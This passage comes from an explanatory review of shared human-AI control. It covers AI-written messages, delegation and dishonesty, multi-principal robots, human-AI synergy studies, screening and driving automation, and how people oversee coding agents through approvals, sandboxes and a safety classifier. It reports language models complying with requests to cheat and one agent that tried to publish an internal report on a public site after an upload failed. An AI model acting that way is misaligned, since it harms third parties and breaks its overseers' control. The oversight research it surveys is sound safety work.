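Ratings of 8 and 2 give 0.8, which is strong evidence of warmth, while 0.5 is no evidence either way. The label moved apologies and blame closer to 0.5. In a second study, it lowered the sender's warmth ratings for thanks and apologies, but not for brags and blame. Both results support the explanation that the label weakens the evidence. They also suggest an unpleasant use for AI, since a person who writes something nasty is judged less harshly if she admits that a machine helped.

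All of this evidence comes from imagined situations with nothing at stake. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used real money, with 1,637 participants. One player wrote a message to win a second player's trust, with or without an AI writing assistant. The second player could then send points to the first player, who received triple the amount and decided how many to return.

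Readers trusted messages written with AI about as much as messages people wrote alone, whether or not they knew AI had been used. In the larger second study, players sent slightly more points in reply to messages people wrote alone, but use of AI accounted for only about 1% of the variation in points. Writers with the assistant finished sooner, so they gained more trust per minute of writing. Messages consisting mostly of AI text seemed to earn fewer points, but few participants used a moderate amount of AI text, which makes the comparison unreliable.

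The results may be compatible. A player deciding how many points to send wants to know whether a stranger will return them, and a well-written promise is about as believable with AI as without. But an apology to a friend is valuable partly because it took effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) similarly found that people often saw it as a sign of care when someone asked an AI how to approach a conversation rather than having it write the words. A designer who wants to protect users' relationships could therefore offer advice before offering text.

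AI can also improve a conversation by changing its tone without changing its content. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and others in which a language model suggested more polite and more validating ways to phrase a political message. The partners rated the conversation as better, and their views on the policy did not shift systematically.

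*Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to blame the AI when a conversation went badly, using it as a scapegoat. Shifting some of the blame to the AI can protect a relationship from the effects of a clumsy message, but it also excuses the sender for a message she chose to send.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Users may also behave differently when their actions affect other people through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die. Participants watched ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average and ten sixes earn 60, so lying could gain them at most about 25 cents.

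Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting | Each result | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of sample reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
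| A broad goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with lying, including the discomfort of seeing themselves as liars. The vaguer the instruction, the easier it is to deny having asked for the result. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put the lie in writing, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't mentioned any lie and can tell herself that the machine decided how to make the money.

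Honesty still dropped from 95% to 75% when participants gave the machine explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected. Such rules leave no doubt about what the participant wanted, so deniability can't be the whole explanation. Having the machine do the reporting seems to make lying easier even when the person has to specify the lie.

The 15% figure also calls for some caution, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. A participant who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three sets of examples. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but a different dial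 could give a rather different percentage.

People give most instructions to AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die task. By their own account, about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, much as with explicit rules, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. Köbis and colleagues then compared how human and machine agents responded, in the die task and in a second task about taxes. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Adding a blunt prohibition on misreporting to the user's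 own message reduced cheating the most, but somebody has to write one for each task.

The tax task is closer to the three-party case because the lie had a victim other than the experimenters. Participants owed the Red Cross 35% of the income they declared. Those who instructed a machine intended it to declare 83% of their income, while those who instructed a human intended 85%. The difference is small for one person, but it would add up if many people filed their taxes this way.

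A fully autonomous system is especially prone to this problem because its principal typically gives it a broad goal and doesn't watch how it gets there. The problem also applies to an AI agent that bargains for its user. Shared control could help if the user has to see and approve the questionable step, because she can then no longer claim that she didn't know. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but none tested it. A simpler safeguard is to let people do such tasks themselves, which 74% of participants in both language studies said they would prefer in future.

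Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group loses out together if its members contribute too little. Selfish players in that game risk their own money, whereas people who misreport a die roll lose nothing. The paper also cites research by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a human. So the person on the other side may also be less honest if she thinks a machine is making the choices.

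### Several principals with conflicting goals

Sometimes the people who deal with each other through a machine are all its principals. A household robot serves everyone who lives there, and they may want different things from it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to this case. Each of $N$ people has a private reward function $R_h$, and the robot tries to maximise

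$$R = W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$$

where $W$ is a welfare function, a rule for combining what different people want. It could add up the rewards or count only the reward of whoever is worst off. The courtesy weight in a self-driving car does a similar job, except that the driver in the next lane has no way to tell the car what braking costs her.

In an assistance game with one person, that person wants the robot to know exactly what she prefers. When there are several people, each gains if the robot favors her preferences, so each has a reason to mislead it. Suppose a thermostat averages the settings of two housemates. If one wants 20 degrees and knows the other will set 18, she can set 22 to get 20. If he then lowers his setting in response and they keep adjusting to each other, both end up at the limits of the dial.

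Fickinger and colleagues show that it is hard to design a system that prevents this. They call a method straightforward if each person has one best strategy whatever the others do. They show that when the robot's later actions matter much more than the demonstrations, a deterministic method can be straightforward only if the robot considers at most two possible outcomes or one person decides alone. This result draws on a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973.

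They also simulated two people who each demonstrated a path through a small grid. Software then inferred a single reward function from both paths. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when her wishes overlapped with the first person's, but by taking a misleading path when the first person wanted something entirely different. In that case, she overshot in her own direction to pull the average back, as with the thermostat.

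However, a person who misleads a robot by demonstration has to live with what she demonstrates. For example, suppose five housemates each cook their own dinner for $d$ evenings while a kitchen robot watches. The robot then cooks one dish for all of them for $r$ evenings, choosing whichever dish the most housemates cooked and tossing a coin if there is a tie. Two housemates always cook pasta and two always cook stew. Ann, the fifth, values an evening of curry at 0.6, pasta at 0.4 and stew at 0.

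If Ann honestly cooks curry, pasta and stew tie and she can expect 0.2 from each of the robot's dinners. If she cooks pasta instead, pasta wins and she gets 0.4 each time. Her totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.6d + 0.2r \qquad\qquad \text{misleading: } 0.4d + 0.4r$$

She does better by misleading the robot than by being honest only if the number of evenings it cooks, $r$, is greater than the number she cooks, $d$. If she cooks on 5 evenings and the robot cooks on 20, she gets 10 by misleading it and 7 by being honest. If she cooks on 20 and the robot cooks on 5, she gets 10 by misleading it and 13 by being honest.

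In a second paper on these games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn enough of the total reward through their own actions. They prove for a setting of this kind that people's work then reveals their preferences honestly. This gives designers a reason, unrelated to the robot's competence, to keep people in control part of the time. The earlier paper proposes such a design, in which the robot decides at each step whether to act or hand control to one of the people, and learns from what that person does. But each turn the robot hands over serves one person's wishes rather than everyone's, so the group gives something up to get honest behavior.

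Neither paper's argument rests on tests with people, and in the model, people mislead the robot whenever they would gain by it. To gain this way, Ann would also have to know what the others are going to cook. In the die experiments, about 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest, although lying would have earned them a few cents more. Housemates who demonstrate their wishes in person may be similarly honest. They may be less honest if each has an AI agent that argues for her and has been told only to get her the dinners she likes.

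## Do people and machines sharing control do better than either alone?

Researchers call it human augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person would alone, and human-AI synergy when they do better than either would alone. The takeover rule in Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm tests produced both.

Augmentation is the test that matters if nobody would let the machine do the job by itself, for instance because the law forbids it. If the machine could work alone, a designer also needs to know about synergy, because a pair can beat the person and still do worse than the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) give an example in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, from an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction before they answered:

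| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The predictions helped people with both tasks, but people and the machine did better together than either did alone only on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, accuracy would have been four points higher if the machine had worked alone.

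### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 such comparisons, called effect sizes, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They expressed each as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, so augmentation was common. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, pairs did worse on average:

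| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show that human-AI pairs gain there. A likely reason for the difference is that creation involves a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

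Comparing the combination with the better of the two alone is slightly unfair to the combination, because each score contains some luck and the higher score tends to be the luckier one. A manager also has to know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the review for generative AI. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. Pairs of a person and an AI again beat people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again fell short of whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35. The second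 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI did by itself.

The shortfall may not have changed, since the confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap and the new shortfall is 0.20 without outliers. If it did grow, stronger AI could be the reason, because there would then be more tasks on which pairs do worse than the machine alone. The gain of 0.53 over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

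For the new review, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no wrong numbers in the data extracted from the 30 papers it checked.

Both reviews cover only some forms of shared autonomy. In over 95% of the systems in the first review, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. This is advice, as Shekhar and colleagues use the term, and doesn't involve the person and the AI sharing control at the same moment.

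### How a person makes a good machine worse

A simple model shows what the person contributes. Say that the person alone is right with probability $h$ and the machine with probability $m$, and that their mistakes are independent. If both are right, so is the pair, and if both are wrong, the pair is wrong. When exactly one is right, the person picks the right answer with probability $s$. The pair's accuracy is then

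$$hm + s\,[\,h(1 - m) + m(1 - h)\,]$$

For the hotel reviews, the person and the AI are both right in 40% of cases, and exactly one of them is right in 48%. When only one is right, someone who always followed the AI would pick the right answer 69% of the time. The participants' results imply that they chose correctly in only about 60% of these cases, so they would have done better to always follow the AI. For the birds, people who always trusted themselves would be right in 61% of such cases, and the participants were right in about 86%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

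The model also shows why better AI can make synergy harder. If the AI reached 95% accuracy on the hotel reviews and people stayed at 55%, they would have to pick the right answer in more than 94 of every 100 disagreements with the AI to do better than it does alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot had a similar reason to stop deferring to a person once its confidence in its own judgment exceeded her reliability.

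Some people ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation (underreliance), while others accept bad ones without looking further (overreliance). Dratsch and others (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 20% and 80%.

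In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when something unusual goes wrong, and people are poorly suited to both jobs.

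People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In a search task, Wolfe and others (2005) found that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Making a machine more reliable therefore makes its remaining faults harder for a supervisor to catch.

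Unused skills also fade, so the operator is out of practice in the situations that are too difficult for the machine. Budzyń and others (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the drop reflects lost skill, comparing examinations with and without AI at a single moment won't show it, and may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided performance has declined.

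### Which remedies help?

Researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy, with mixed results. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence had a significant effect. In the 2026 review, pairs gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Explanations are hard to use if people are never told whether the AI was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the 74 papers of the 2024 review and argues for experiments that test how people learn to work with an AI.

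Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and others (2021) had participants decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

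Bainbridge suggested that operators get practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impossible, by training on a simulator. The Polish study didn't test whether regular examinations without AI would have prevented the drop.

Dividing the work looks more promising. If the machine does only the parts it does better, the person doesn't have to judge between two complete answers. The first review contained just three such experiments. Their average synergy was +0.22, which could easily be chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results on both tests. Vaccaro and her co-authors examined many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments.

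### Sorting mammograms by risk

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

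Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The detection and workload figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel:

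| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal. It didn't establish that AI support lowers the rate, because the interval includes 1.

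The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown up within two years. Some may be cancers that doctors caught early, while others may be growths that would never have caused symptoms, and treating those does harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should give a better answer, since early detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find later. Kristina Lång, a senior member of the research team, told The ASCO Post that studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness are still needed.

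The unchanged specificity suggests radiologists did not rely too heavily on the software. If they had called women back whenever it marked something, they would have sent many more healthy women for further tests.

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't. No group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show synergy. It is still an unusually demanding test of augmentation, because in most cases one radiologist with AI replaced two without it.

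Sorting also concentrates the cancers in the mammograms that get two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, found that an older version of one model gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A workload cut of 44% lowers the average from 2 readings per woman to 1.12, so roughly 12% of mammograms had two readers. If MASAI's software sorted about as well as that model, nearly 5% of the mammograms with two readers contained a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest.

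This puts the radiologists' effort where it is most useful, but it also creates Bainbridge's problem in the larger group of low-risk images. A radiologist who reads a thousand of these to find one cancer has good reason to expect the next image to be clear. The overall results suggest that this did not cancel out the benefits during the trial, which enrolled women for under two years, but the problem may get worse as radiologists become used to the scores.

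### Partial automation in cars

Partial automation, or SAE Level 2, divides the work the other way round. The software drives, usually on a motorway, and the driver watches for its mistakes, which is the job Bainbridge said people do badly.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have found little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer (IIHS, 2024). HLDI compared insurance claims for cars of the same models with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and BMWs and Minis had 13% fewer. Adding partial automation did not significantly reduce claims further in either group.

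Police records at first seemed to contradict this. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared Rogues with those that had no crash avoidance features, across 17 states:

| Equipment | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps a distance | 54% |
| Partial automation | 62% |

But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on and its lane-centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, possibly because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, according to Nissan's marketing materials. Cicchino concluded that people should not mistake partial automation for a safety feature.

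Neither data set shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars were five to eleven years old by 2024, so newer systems could be better. The results do rule out a large benefit in the models studied, unless drivers hardly used the system.

Emergency braking has a much better record. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), a more recent HLDI study found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with that feature alone. One plausible reason is that emergency braking reverses Bainbridge's arrangement. The driver stays busy driving, and the machine, which doesn't get bored, brakes only in the rare moment when she fails to.

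Carmakers have tried to keep drivers attentive under partial automation, but there is little evidence yet that their methods reduce crashes. In 2024 IIHS rated how well such systems prevent misuse and gave an overall rating of "poor" to systems from eight brands, including Tesla, BMW and Ford (Claims Journal, *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). HLDI found no extra benefit from a driver attention alert (The Truth About Cars, *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety*). That alert comes on only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, which may happen too rarely to affect insurance claims. Even an attentive driver needs several seconds to take over.

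### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The record of fully autonomous cars is much better, at least for Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison seems to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and others at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. The human benchmark combines state mileage data with police-reported crashes, for the same vehicle types, road types and locations.

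Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile that caused any injury, set off an airbag, or involved a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven types of crash was significantly more frequent.

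*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by researchers outside the company, reached a similar conclusion. It found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference varied by city, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

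Deciding which crashes to count was difficult. Until June 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo car.

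Such judgements are subjective, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. At the human crash rate, Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles would have produced about 203 reportable crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

Injuries are harder to compare because many robotaxis are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) finds that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and in 66% of those involving a human driver. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the gap, and that part of the reduction in injuries isn't evidence of better driving.

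### Why the two records can't be set side by side

A reader could conclude that cars are safer when people leave the driving to the software entirely. That may be true, but these studies can't establish it, because they compare different things:

| | Partial automation | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mostly motorways when switched on, but the insurance data include all roads | City streets, without motorways in the Teoh study |
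| Compared with | The same models with less equipment | Human drivers in general |
| System in use during the crash | Unknown | Yes |
| Source | Insurance claims and police reports | Company reports, judged against police reports |

How safe a system looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Comparisons with human drivers in general include drunk drivers and people in old cars without emergency braking, whereas a Rogue with partial automation is compared with another fairly new Rogue. Insurance data on Waymo partly correct for this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Bodily injury claims were 92% and 90% lower. Newer cars therefore explain very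 little of Waymo's advantage, but this comparison doesn't isolate the drivers who use partial automation or the roads on which they use it.

Robotaxis also get some human help. Waymo's staff respond to automated requests for advice from its cars, so a crash rate per mile measures the software and that help together. The federal data can't be used to separate the two, because their category for remote staff doesn't distinguish people who drive a car from people who advise it, and Waymo reports its driverless crashes as having no operator.

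A better comparison would use the same software with and without a person at the wheel. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes happened under human supervision. But it publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so outsiders can't calculate whether supervision made its cars safer.

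## How do people and AI agents that use software divide control?

The division of control is easier to study in AI agents than in cars, because an agent's software logs each instruction, approval and interruption. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer.

Suppose that the owner of a small online shop wants delivery to be free on orders over €50, and asks a coding agent to change the shop's software. She is both principal and operator, and her customers are other people whom a mistake could affect. Some of what she does specifies the goal and some of it controls what the agent does:

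| Step | What happens | What her input does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She asks for free delivery over €50 | Specifies the goal |
| Plan | The agent proposes to change the price calculation, add a test and delete an old table of charges | Specifies the goal further and controls whether work starts |
| Tool use | The agent edits files and runs commands | Nothing, unless she steps in |
| Permission request | The agent stops before deleting the table and shows her the command | Controls one action |
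| Interruption | She stops the agent when it starts to rewrite the tax calculation | Controls the work, and specifies the goal if she explains why |
| Review | She checks the changed lines and keeps or discards them | Controls the result, and her corrections specify the next round |

A user who refuses to let an agent delete a table may want to keep it for good or only to make a backup first. An agent that interprets the refusal as narrowly as possible could empty the table instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They recommend that tools let people indicate whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may just be tired of the prompts.

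### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent the company sells. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single level of autonomy, like those Feng and his co-authors propose, can't represent this split.

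Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the length of "turns", the stretches of work an agent does before it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes. By January 2026 this threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it has since fallen somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause.

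People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely overall, because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one and so have less need to interrupt.

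The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped more often to find out what people wanted than to get permission. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, while 11% were to get approval for an action. People most often interrupted for a similar reason, to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

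These are Anthropic's data about its own product, and the company benefits if customers trust that product to work alone. Claude also classified the sessions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code. The longest turns were similar in length, with one in a thousand lasting almost an hour. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in another 45.7%, mostly by correcting it or reporting failures. Developers therefore correct the agent mainly after it has stopped, so counting only interruptions misses most of their objections.

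Baumann and colleagues also write that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. That can be true even if agents ask more often than people interrupt them, because both may happen in only a small share of turns.

### Does expertise help people direct an agent?

In Anthropic's study, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. One instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Much of that gap reflects differences in their work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% in total, compared with the unadjusted 140%.

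In 15% of novices' sessions, the transcript confirmed success, for example by showing that tests passed. The figure was 28% to 33% for intermediate and more advanced users. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded only about five percentage points more often than people in other jobs.

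It is hard to tell from the ratings how much expertise itself contributes to success, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went smoothly. It still seems reasonable that people steer agents better when they can recognise a wrong answer. For example, a shop owner who knows her delivery rules can spot a wrong delivery charge without reading any code.

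### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. At one point in each session, the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the usual harmless one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful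 with their own files. But they would have to be much more careful for their approval to be a reliable safeguard.

This is approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop examining them. The rarity of dangerous commands encourages it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds, a user has to read for an average of 2.8 hours to come across one. Radiologists who look for rare cancers have a similar problem, but searching is their main task, while permission requests interrupt the user's other work.

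In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests that would write or delete files or give the agent extra privileges. This scrutiny helps only if the request shows what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code inside the script to run. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval.

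### Approving the plan instead of each step

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in terms the user can compare with what she wanted. The shop owner may not know whether a command is safe, but she can tell that a plan to change the tax calculation has nothing to do with delivery.

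People may reject plans more often than commands partly because plans are wrong more often. Plan approval also can't cover what the agent does when a plan fails. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone reading a plan to upload the report would not have expected that.

### Setting limits in advance

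A user can decide beforehand what an agent may do. For example, the user can run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only certain files and connections. These limits hold whatever the user approves later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. It is easier to tell the agent always to allow a type of action, but doing so silently widens what the agent can do. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule that lets the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking. Anthropic treats such a rule as essentially the same as allowing every command, because a program can do almost anything.

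Written rules can also fail because people put off the decision. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote policies in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or had a model review the actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and people then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. To avoid approval fatigue, a limit has to block the action instead of asking about it. Many users have some such limits in mind. In the survey, 61.7% of respondents would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let an agent act as system administrator.

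### Letting software screen the actions

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which became the default for most of Claude Code's subscription plans in August 2026. A separate program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Decisions therefore go back to the user because of the classifier's judgement, rather than a calculation of the value of asking.

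On the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, auto mode did far better than people:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. If the testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That review would have added about half a percentage point, but it would have meant asking people about nearly every command again.

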